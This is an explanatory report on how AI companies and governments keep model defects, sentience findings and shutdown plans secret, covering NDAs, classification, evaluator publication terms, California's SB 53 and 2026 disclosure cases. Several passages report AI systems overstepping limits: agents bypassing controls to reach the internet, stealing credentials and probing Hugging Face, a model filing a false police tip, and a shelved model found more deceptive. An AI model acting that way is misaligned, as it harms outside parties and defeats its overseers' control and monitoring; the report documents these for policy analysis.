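# Secrecy, leaks and whistleblowing about AI model defects, sentience findings and planned shutdowns

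## What is kept secret about AI models, and by what rules

Companies that build AI models, the trained computer programs behind chatbots and other products, learn a lot about them that outsiders don't know. Government agencies that test or buy models learn some of it too. Much of this information stays private for ordinary business reasons. The people who hold it are in a harder position when it concerns faults in a model, evidence that a model might be able to feel, or plans to take a model out of use, because outsiders may have a strong interest in knowing.

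A defect is a known fault in a model or its safeguards, such as unsafe behaviour, a security weakness or a failed safety test. The first to know are usually the engineers and testers who probe a model before release, the security staff, and any outside evaluators given access under contract. Managers hear of serious defects when they decide whether to release the model. In government, the agencies that run their own tests know about defects.

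A sentience finding is a research result that bears on whether an AI system has experiences that feel good or bad to it, even if it doesn't settle the question. Fewer people know about these findings, typically the researchers who study a model's inner workings or possible welfare and the executives they report to. A planned shutdown is an unannounced decision to retire, withdraw or delete a model. News of it tends to spread more widely inside a company, because lawyers, product managers and the engineers who run the servers all have to prepare. Large customers sometimes get early warning too.

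The public's lack of information is best documented for defects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It found that outsiders lack information on subjects including safety and security practices and testing before release, and recommended legal protection for whistleblowers as one remedy.

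Three sets of rules keep such information secret: contract and company policy, trade secret law, and national security classification. They can overlap, and an insider who is wrong about which ones apply can badly misjudge the risk of speaking.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Most secrecy inside an AI company comes from contracts. New employees sign a nondisclosure agreement, a promise not to reveal what they learn at work. Company policy specifies who may open which files, who must approve a research paper, and who may talk to reporters. Outside testers and business customers sign similar terms. A company can make almost any internal fact confidential, even one that is neither valuable nor dangerous, by getting people to agree to keep it secret, although the law limits what it can enforce.

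The remedies are private too. The company can dismiss the employee, sue for damages, or withhold pay or shares where the contract allows it. Few technology workers have tested such agreements in public. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* counts Christopher Wylie among the first who did. Wylie risked liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements when he revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles, and federal inquiries followed.

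A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A nondisclosure agreement is often one of those steps, so contract and trade secret law often protect the same information. The agreement binds the people who signed it, while trade secret law can also apply to a rival who acquires the secret knowing that someone took it improperly.

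Training methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) easily fit the definition of a trade secret. Defects fit it less clearly. A company can argue that competitors would profit from knowing which safeguards failed, but its silence also protects its reputation. A model's retirement date has some value to rivals hoping to win over its customers, at least until the date is announced. The economic value of a sentience finding is harder to identify, and a company would probably rely on confidentiality agreements instead.

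Katyal argues that, more broadly, trade secrecy can hide an algorithm's faults from the people they harm. Many algorithms are hard to scrutinize because they are proprietary, and courts have often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

### Classification

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and which remains in force. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, named the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* in August 2026.

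Section 1.1 of the order sets four conditions, and information must meet all of them:

1. An official with "original classification authority", meaning written authority to classify information in the first instance, makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it on the government's behalf, or controls it.
3. The information falls into at least one of eight categories. Those closest to AI are scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, intelligence activities, and weapons of mass destruction.
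4. The official judges it reasonable to expect damage to national security from an unauthorised disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

Officials classify information as "Confidential" if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information at all must not classify it.

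Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads, other officials whom the President designates, and government officials with delegated authority may make the original decision to classify information. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations that year: 694 at the Top Secret level, 963 at Secret and 4 at Confidential. No one can hold this authority as an employee of an AI company. A contractor's employee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Contractors can, however, copy existing markings onto new documents that repeat or summarise classified material, so a company's files may contain properly classified pages that a company engineer typed.

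The condition about ownership and control is the main one that keeps ordinary company information out of the system. A test that a company designs, pays for and runs on its own model belongs to the company. A report that an agency writes about the model is government information, and so is research that a company carries out for the government under contract. The status of material that a company hands over voluntarily is less clear, because the order's definitions do not explain the word "control". Disputes about such material are likely to become more common, since Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities through a classified process.

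Section 1.7 bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. "Organisation" includes companies, so an official could not lawfully classify a defect just to spare a developer bad publicity. A separate clause bars the classification of basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

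It is unclear how well these bans work. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on secrecy, still treated overclassification as a longstanding problem in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of the guides that agencies use to decide what to classify and found eight deficient in some respect. The order also gives no one a right they can enforce against the government in court. People with authorised access who think a marking is improper can challenge it inside the agency and then appeal to an interagency panel, but they cannot simply treat the marking as void.

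### How private work can become secret

Two American statutes reach past the ownership condition. Under them, work that a private person did with private money can become secret by law.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Commissioner of Patents shows defence agencies any patent application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would cause such harm, the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* expressly extends this rule to inventions in which the government has no property interest. An order lasts a year in peacetime, and the agency can have it renewed annually. The applicant may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

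Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that inventors get little warning because the current list of topics that trigger a review is classified. The last version the public can read dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. Nestor argues that secrecy orders may be unconstitutional restraints on speech, and that inventors have great difficulty getting a court to hear that argument.

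Orders against private inventors are rare. Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which publishes patent office figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Of the 356 orders issued that year, none were against private inventors. There were 21, 29, 1 and 25 new orders against private inventors in the previous four years, so the five-year average is about 15. The Act matters for AI mainly when a company tries to patent a technique. It does not cover test reports or plans to retire a model, and a company that keeps a method as a trade secret does not file the patent application that could lead to an order.

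The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is narrower and stricter. It creates a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Declassified data is excluded. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress carried the Manhattan Project's rigid wartime controls over into the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946.

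Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, without an official's decision. It is usually described as "born classified", and the House Committee on Government Operations attached a study of that concept to its 1980 report on the secrecy of private ideas. On the plain wording of the definition, testers at AI companies who check whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon could produce Restricted Data with no agency involved.

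### Why the label matters

When people at AI companies call an internal document "classified", it is usually only confidential, meaning that a contract, company policy or trade secret law protects it. The terms are easy to confuse because "Confidential" is also the lowest level of government classification. Whether a document is classified depends on who made the decision and under what authority, so a company's own label does not bring a document under Executive Order 13526.

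An employee who reveals information that is confidential but not classified normally risks dismissal or a lawsuit. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, but only if the thief intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An employee who reveals classified information may go to prison under criminal statutes separate from the executive order, which itself provides for penalties such as reprimand, suspension, removal and loss of access to secrets. Violating a secrecy order on an invention can also lead to up to two years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

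Information stops being a trade secret once it becomes generally known, but classified information stays classified even after someone leaks it. An employee with a security clearance (government permission to see classified material) therefore cannot safely confirm a story based on such a leak, even after a newspaper has printed it.

### Leaks, whistleblowing and protected disclosures

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of secret information, whatever the motive. An employee who sells a release schedule to a rival and one who warns a reporter about a dangerous fault have both leaked.

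Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator, a legislator or, in some cases, the press. It can also be a leak, unless the report goes through an approved channel.

A disclosure is protected if a law forbids retaliation for it, which depends on what is disclosed, who discloses it and who receives it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or equity, loss of a security clearance, and other penalties imposed because of the disclosure. An accurate, well-meant disclosure can still be unprotected, for instance because the insider chose the wrong recipient.

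### Three test disclosures

Laws on this subject are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. The three cases below are invented. Each has an ordinary version, in which the information is confidential, and a version in which it is also classified.

| Test disclosure | Ordinary version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| **A: a defect** | An engineer knows that a model already in public use has a serious fault that the company has not fixed. | A government agency found the same fault in its own tests and classified its report as Secret. The engineer has a clearance and has read the report. |
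| **B: a sentience finding** | A researcher holds an unpublished result suggesting that a model may suffer. | The researcher obtained the result under contract to a defence agency, using a model built for that agency, and the agency classified it. |
| **C: a planned shutdown** | An employee knows that the company will withdraw a widely used model next month. | An intelligence agency depends on the model and has classified the withdrawal plan, because the date would reveal a gap in its capabilities. The employee has a clearance and is helping with the replacement. |

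In the classified version of A, the engineer may know about the fault from both company work and the agency's report. The company's own knowledge does not become government property just because an agency later reached the same conclusion. But an engineer who describes the fault in public would want proof of where each detail came from.

The case for classification looks weakest in B. On most views, whether a model can suffer is a question of basic science, so an official would have to show that the result clearly relates to national security. The agency might argue that the experiment reveals details of the model's design or capabilities. The researcher could challenge the marking, but the result would stay classified during the challenge.

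That delay would make an appeal useless to the employee in C, because the model would almost certainly be gone before the panel ruled. The appeals panel had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and the Information Security Oversight Office traced over half of them to agencies that had missed their deadlines. Unlike in A, the company in C may have done nothing wrong. Companies routinely retire products, and an employee who announces a withdrawal early is leaking rather than whistleblowing unless the withdrawal endangers someone or breaks a law.

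## How AI companies keep known defects confidential

To keep a fault like the one in test disclosure A confidential, a company can use staff nondisclosure agreements, trade secret claims, limits on file access, leak investigations, and contracts that control what outside evaluators publish. Companies mostly use these measures to protect product plans and training methods.

### Agreements not to talk, and OpenAI's exit papers

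An engineer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement cannot reveal facts about a model's defects. A non-disparagement agreement also bars criticism, even if it rests entirely on public information, so an engineer who has signed one cannot say after leaving that the company is careless about defects.

The best-known dispute over such terms began in April 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement. The next month, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement barred people who signed it from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that his was about 85% of his family's net worth.

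Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some signed by Altman. Within about a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless OpenAI had promised not to criticise them in return. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman later said that the company had removed the clauses so that employees could "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". OpenAI's defence that it had never used the equity clause is weak, because employees deciding whether to speak could not know that it never would.

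In July 2024 whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's employee agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Their letter, which the Washington Post obtained, alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement's wording can therefore break the rule even if the company never enforces it. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The SEC usually investigates in private, and a complaint does not oblige it to act.

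Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has also protected some employees who report catastrophic risks. But none of this ended the ordinary duty to keep company information confidential. An engineer who leaves OpenAI today can probably call its safety work poor, but could still be sued for publishing the test result that shows this.

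### Trade secrets, closed files and leak investigations

Companies often keep a defect quiet by cutting material before publication and citing commercial sensitivity. They seldom need to sue over trade secrets. But commercially sensitive facts can also matter for safety. For example, regulators could use a measurement of how much a model speeds up its developer's research to judge how soon more dangerous models will arrive, and rivals could use it to decide what to copy.

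Limits on internal access prevent leaks because employees cannot leak a test result they have never seen. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project may discuss it. While the company was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before talking about it in a shared office. Tenting protects valuable work from spies, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice that a manager has understated a fault.

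After a leak, the company can compare its access records with what became public and question the people who had seen the material. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner has said the document was a brainstorming note on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, also after an investigation into the handling of sensitive information. The three dispute OpenAI's account.

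### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can find faults that a company's staff have missed. They do not rely on the company for a salary, but they need it to give them access, and it can set conditions in return. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that nondisclosure agreements covered results before release. It also had the final say over its system cards, the public documents that describe how it tested a new model.

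METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has documented in detail how such terms worked in practice. When METR (2025) reviewed the safety testing of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of a paper, saying that drafts are confidential. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was cut from its GPT-5 report, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. METR (2025) also read both the full and public versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions justified on balance.

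Those edits were mild, but the companies could have made larger ones. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. They had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose any redactions.

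In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. On 5 October, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports.

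Anthropic's terms became public on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that the six-member team can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and OpenAI's announcement contains others.

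| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Redact** | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. | OpenAI can redact confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, it cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| **Reveal that redactions exist** | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. |
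| **Delay** | NDTV reports no right to delay. | OpenAI can request a delay. |
| **Veto** | Anthropic has none over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Evaluators in its lowest tier need approval to publish. | OpenAI has none over whole reports. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| **Withhold from evaluators** | METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. | The assessors have no access to internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they may talk to. |

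Apollo has also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can confirm it independently. Suppose the engineer in A works at OpenAI and mentions the fault to an Apollo assessor. If OpenAI declined to confirm the fault and Apollo could not find it in the data, Apollo could say that OpenAI had refused to give an attestation, but could not publish what the engineer said.

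Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains that Apollo, which is assessing OpenAI, must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI would therefore learn of any unlisted employee who wanted to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet. It can also withhold material from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the quoted words come from Apollo's announcement.

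In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed why being able to disclose redactions matters. METR said it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. He also described the project as separate from the new evaluator programme. The project's terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, so the episode does not show how the narrower October terms will work.

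METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders would have had trouble discovering this without the private material.

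### What California makes developers reveal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

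A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The law defines these, roughly, as risks that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In that report, a large developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far it involved outside evaluators. Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

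Other information goes only to the state. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
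- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

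California's public records law normally lets people request documents that state agencies hold. SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the internal-use summaries, and reports from employees it covers. The emergency office will publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year from 2027. Officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

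The engineer's fault in A could easily go unreported under these rules. A known fault is not an incident until one of the four events has happened. The developer must publish the transparency report at release, which may be before the fault is discovered. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, but many serious faults, such as a leak of users' private data, pose no catastrophic risk.

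### Who knew what, and when, in three 2026 cases

The following dates separate the time a company took to notice a problem from the time it then kept the problem to itself.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When affected outsiders knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents at Hugging Face: July intrusion** | July | By 21 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
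| **OpenAI agents at Hugging Face: earlier activity** | From 13 May | Partly by August | OpenAI sent notice of newly found activity in September | Partly in August, more in September |
| **Anthropic's false police tip** | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra's failed tests** | Before 28 September | Before 28 September | 28 September | 28 September |

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet, in what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August report on the intrusion mentioned that the agents had also stolen a Hugging Face user's credential in May.

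In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters of evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two accounts and probed Hugging Face from 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this activity went beyond what OpenAI had reported, though they saw no sign that it had led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had found.

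Ignorance probably explains part of OpenAI's delay. The company has said that, with hindsight, "some early signals" should have led it to respond sooner. In another incident, at the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI employees did not at first realise that the company's AI was responsible, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. But OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued the company in November and described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not yet tested that count, but if it is right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

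On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, so poor detection accounts for most of the delay.

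Anthropic published its report two days later. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved in its other cases. The public report left one government website unnamed. Anthropic had moved faster in July, after a review showed that its models might have gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. It began that review on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and notified the affected parties on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April, so detection was slow there too.

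OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but never did. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the model after internal safety tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

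In this case the safeguards seem to have worked, and the news came out before the planned release. Earlier delays at OpenAI attracted less notice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit obligations, points out that the dates and reasons are still missing. SB 53 would not make them public, because a developer that shelves a model before release does not have to publish a transparency report on it.

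SB 53's incident rules would not have helped the Philadelphia police much either, since a false tip that injured nobody does not fit any of the four categories. The Hugging Face intrusion could qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even then, the 15-day report would have gone to the state, and the public could not have requested it.

### The case for secrecy, and software's deadlines

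Companies say they keep defects quiet mainly because details help attackers, fixes take time, and rivals would benefit. Software companies have long made the same arguments about security flaws, and the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, gives it a fixed time to fix the flaw, and then publishes even if the vendor has not finished. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. If the vendor meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days after the fix so that users can install it.

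The worry about attackers justifies withholding instructions for exploiting a flaw, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that the flaw exists. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. An AI company could do much the same for the fault in A. But a technique that defeats one model's safeguards sometimes works on other companies' models, so a single developer's repair may not end the danger. The same problem arises when many software products share code, and people who find flaws in that code deal with it by warning several vendors before they publish.

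The time needed for repairs is a reason to delay disclosure, but the delay has to end. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in 2010 that vendors became about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. This suggests open-ended secrecy slows repairs. AI companies can sometimes move quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The joint work took place in July 2025, and OpenAI published its account on 12 September, within 90 days.

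Those were conventional software flaws, at least in part. A fault in what a model has learned may need retraining, and developers may struggle to prove that it is gone, so a longer deadline would be reasonable. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it for everyone at once, whereas software vendors often have to wait for users to install a patch. If the company has released the weights publicly, it cannot recall the copies.

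Commercial harm to the vendor does not extend the deadline in coordinated disclosure. McCandlish made a better argument about rivals, that full publication of METR's evidence "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". If faster AI development is itself dangerous, a deadline does not solve the problem, because the information may still help rivals long after the company has fixed any defect. But that argument concerns methods that make models more capable, whereas telling rivals that a safeguard fails would mostly help them check their own safeguards.

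The larger difference between the two industries is who can enforce a deadline. Software researchers can often find flaws in products they have bought or downloaded, so vendors know the researchers can publish without permission. The people most likely to find a hidden fault in an AI model are employees and evaluators who have signed agreements not to reveal it. Wiedermann-Moeller was free to speak about Hugging Face because he worked for neither company, and he found the May activity about four months after it began.

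## How governments classify AI test results

Governments also test AI models and, unlike companies, can classify the results. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the United States has been moving part of its testing into the classification system. The order's testing rules concern only cyber capabilities, such as how well a model can break into computer systems. They do not cover help with biological weapons, deceptive behaviour or sentience.

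### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified way of measuring models and a voluntary framework through which developers could submit them. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share the main responsibility. In the White House text, the process has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of tests that measure cyber capabilities, and use it to set a threshold.
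2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development passes that threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cyber policy) and other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
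5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Insider-risk rules, such as logging who opens which file, guard against people who misuse their legitimate access. The conditions read most naturally as protecting the developer from careless or dishonest officials, but the wording would also allow an agreement that binds the developer's own staff. Logs meant to catch a spy will also record an employee who copies a test result to show to a member of Congress.

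Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer therefore has no right to see how its own model scored, and the order gives nobody a right to sue over it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part, though Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

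The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers don't take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Developers may still feel some pressure to take part, though. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models.

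### The halt to CAISI's publications

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian unit of the Commerce Department, was the main public source of American government test results. About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still testing models internally. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science director about the reported halt, and his office posted the letter as *CAISI Letter* (2026).

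A CAISI assessment withheld under an instruction not to publish stays unclassified unless an authorised official marks it as classified, although a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets from it may still be committing a crime. CAISI had little formal basis for resisting the instruction. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency, so publication had depended on the government's willingness to keep publishing.

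Publication has resumed only in part. On 23 July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the strongest American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. The assessment does not name the American models and gives only their average results. CAISI's web page also carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

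The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The first claim is too broad, because on 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026); "SI" is the administration's preferred term for AI. But that guidance is about how to run tests, and neither it nor the Kimi K3 assessment discloses how a named American model performed.

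Weaknesses in Chinese models are probably easier to publish because the disclosure doesn't harm American companies. Moonshot was also about to release Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough computing power could soon have run similar tests.

The British institute's findings on American models reach the public, often through the developers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. This is more openness than CAISI now offers, but readers of a system card cannot tell which of the institute's findings the developer left out.

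### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The order describes the benchmarking process as classified, but not the voluntary framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and that the administration would not disclose its contents. The official reportedly added that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

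Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), sent on 7 August, the group asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the framework's complete text and other records. Ten days later the cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) later filed in court.

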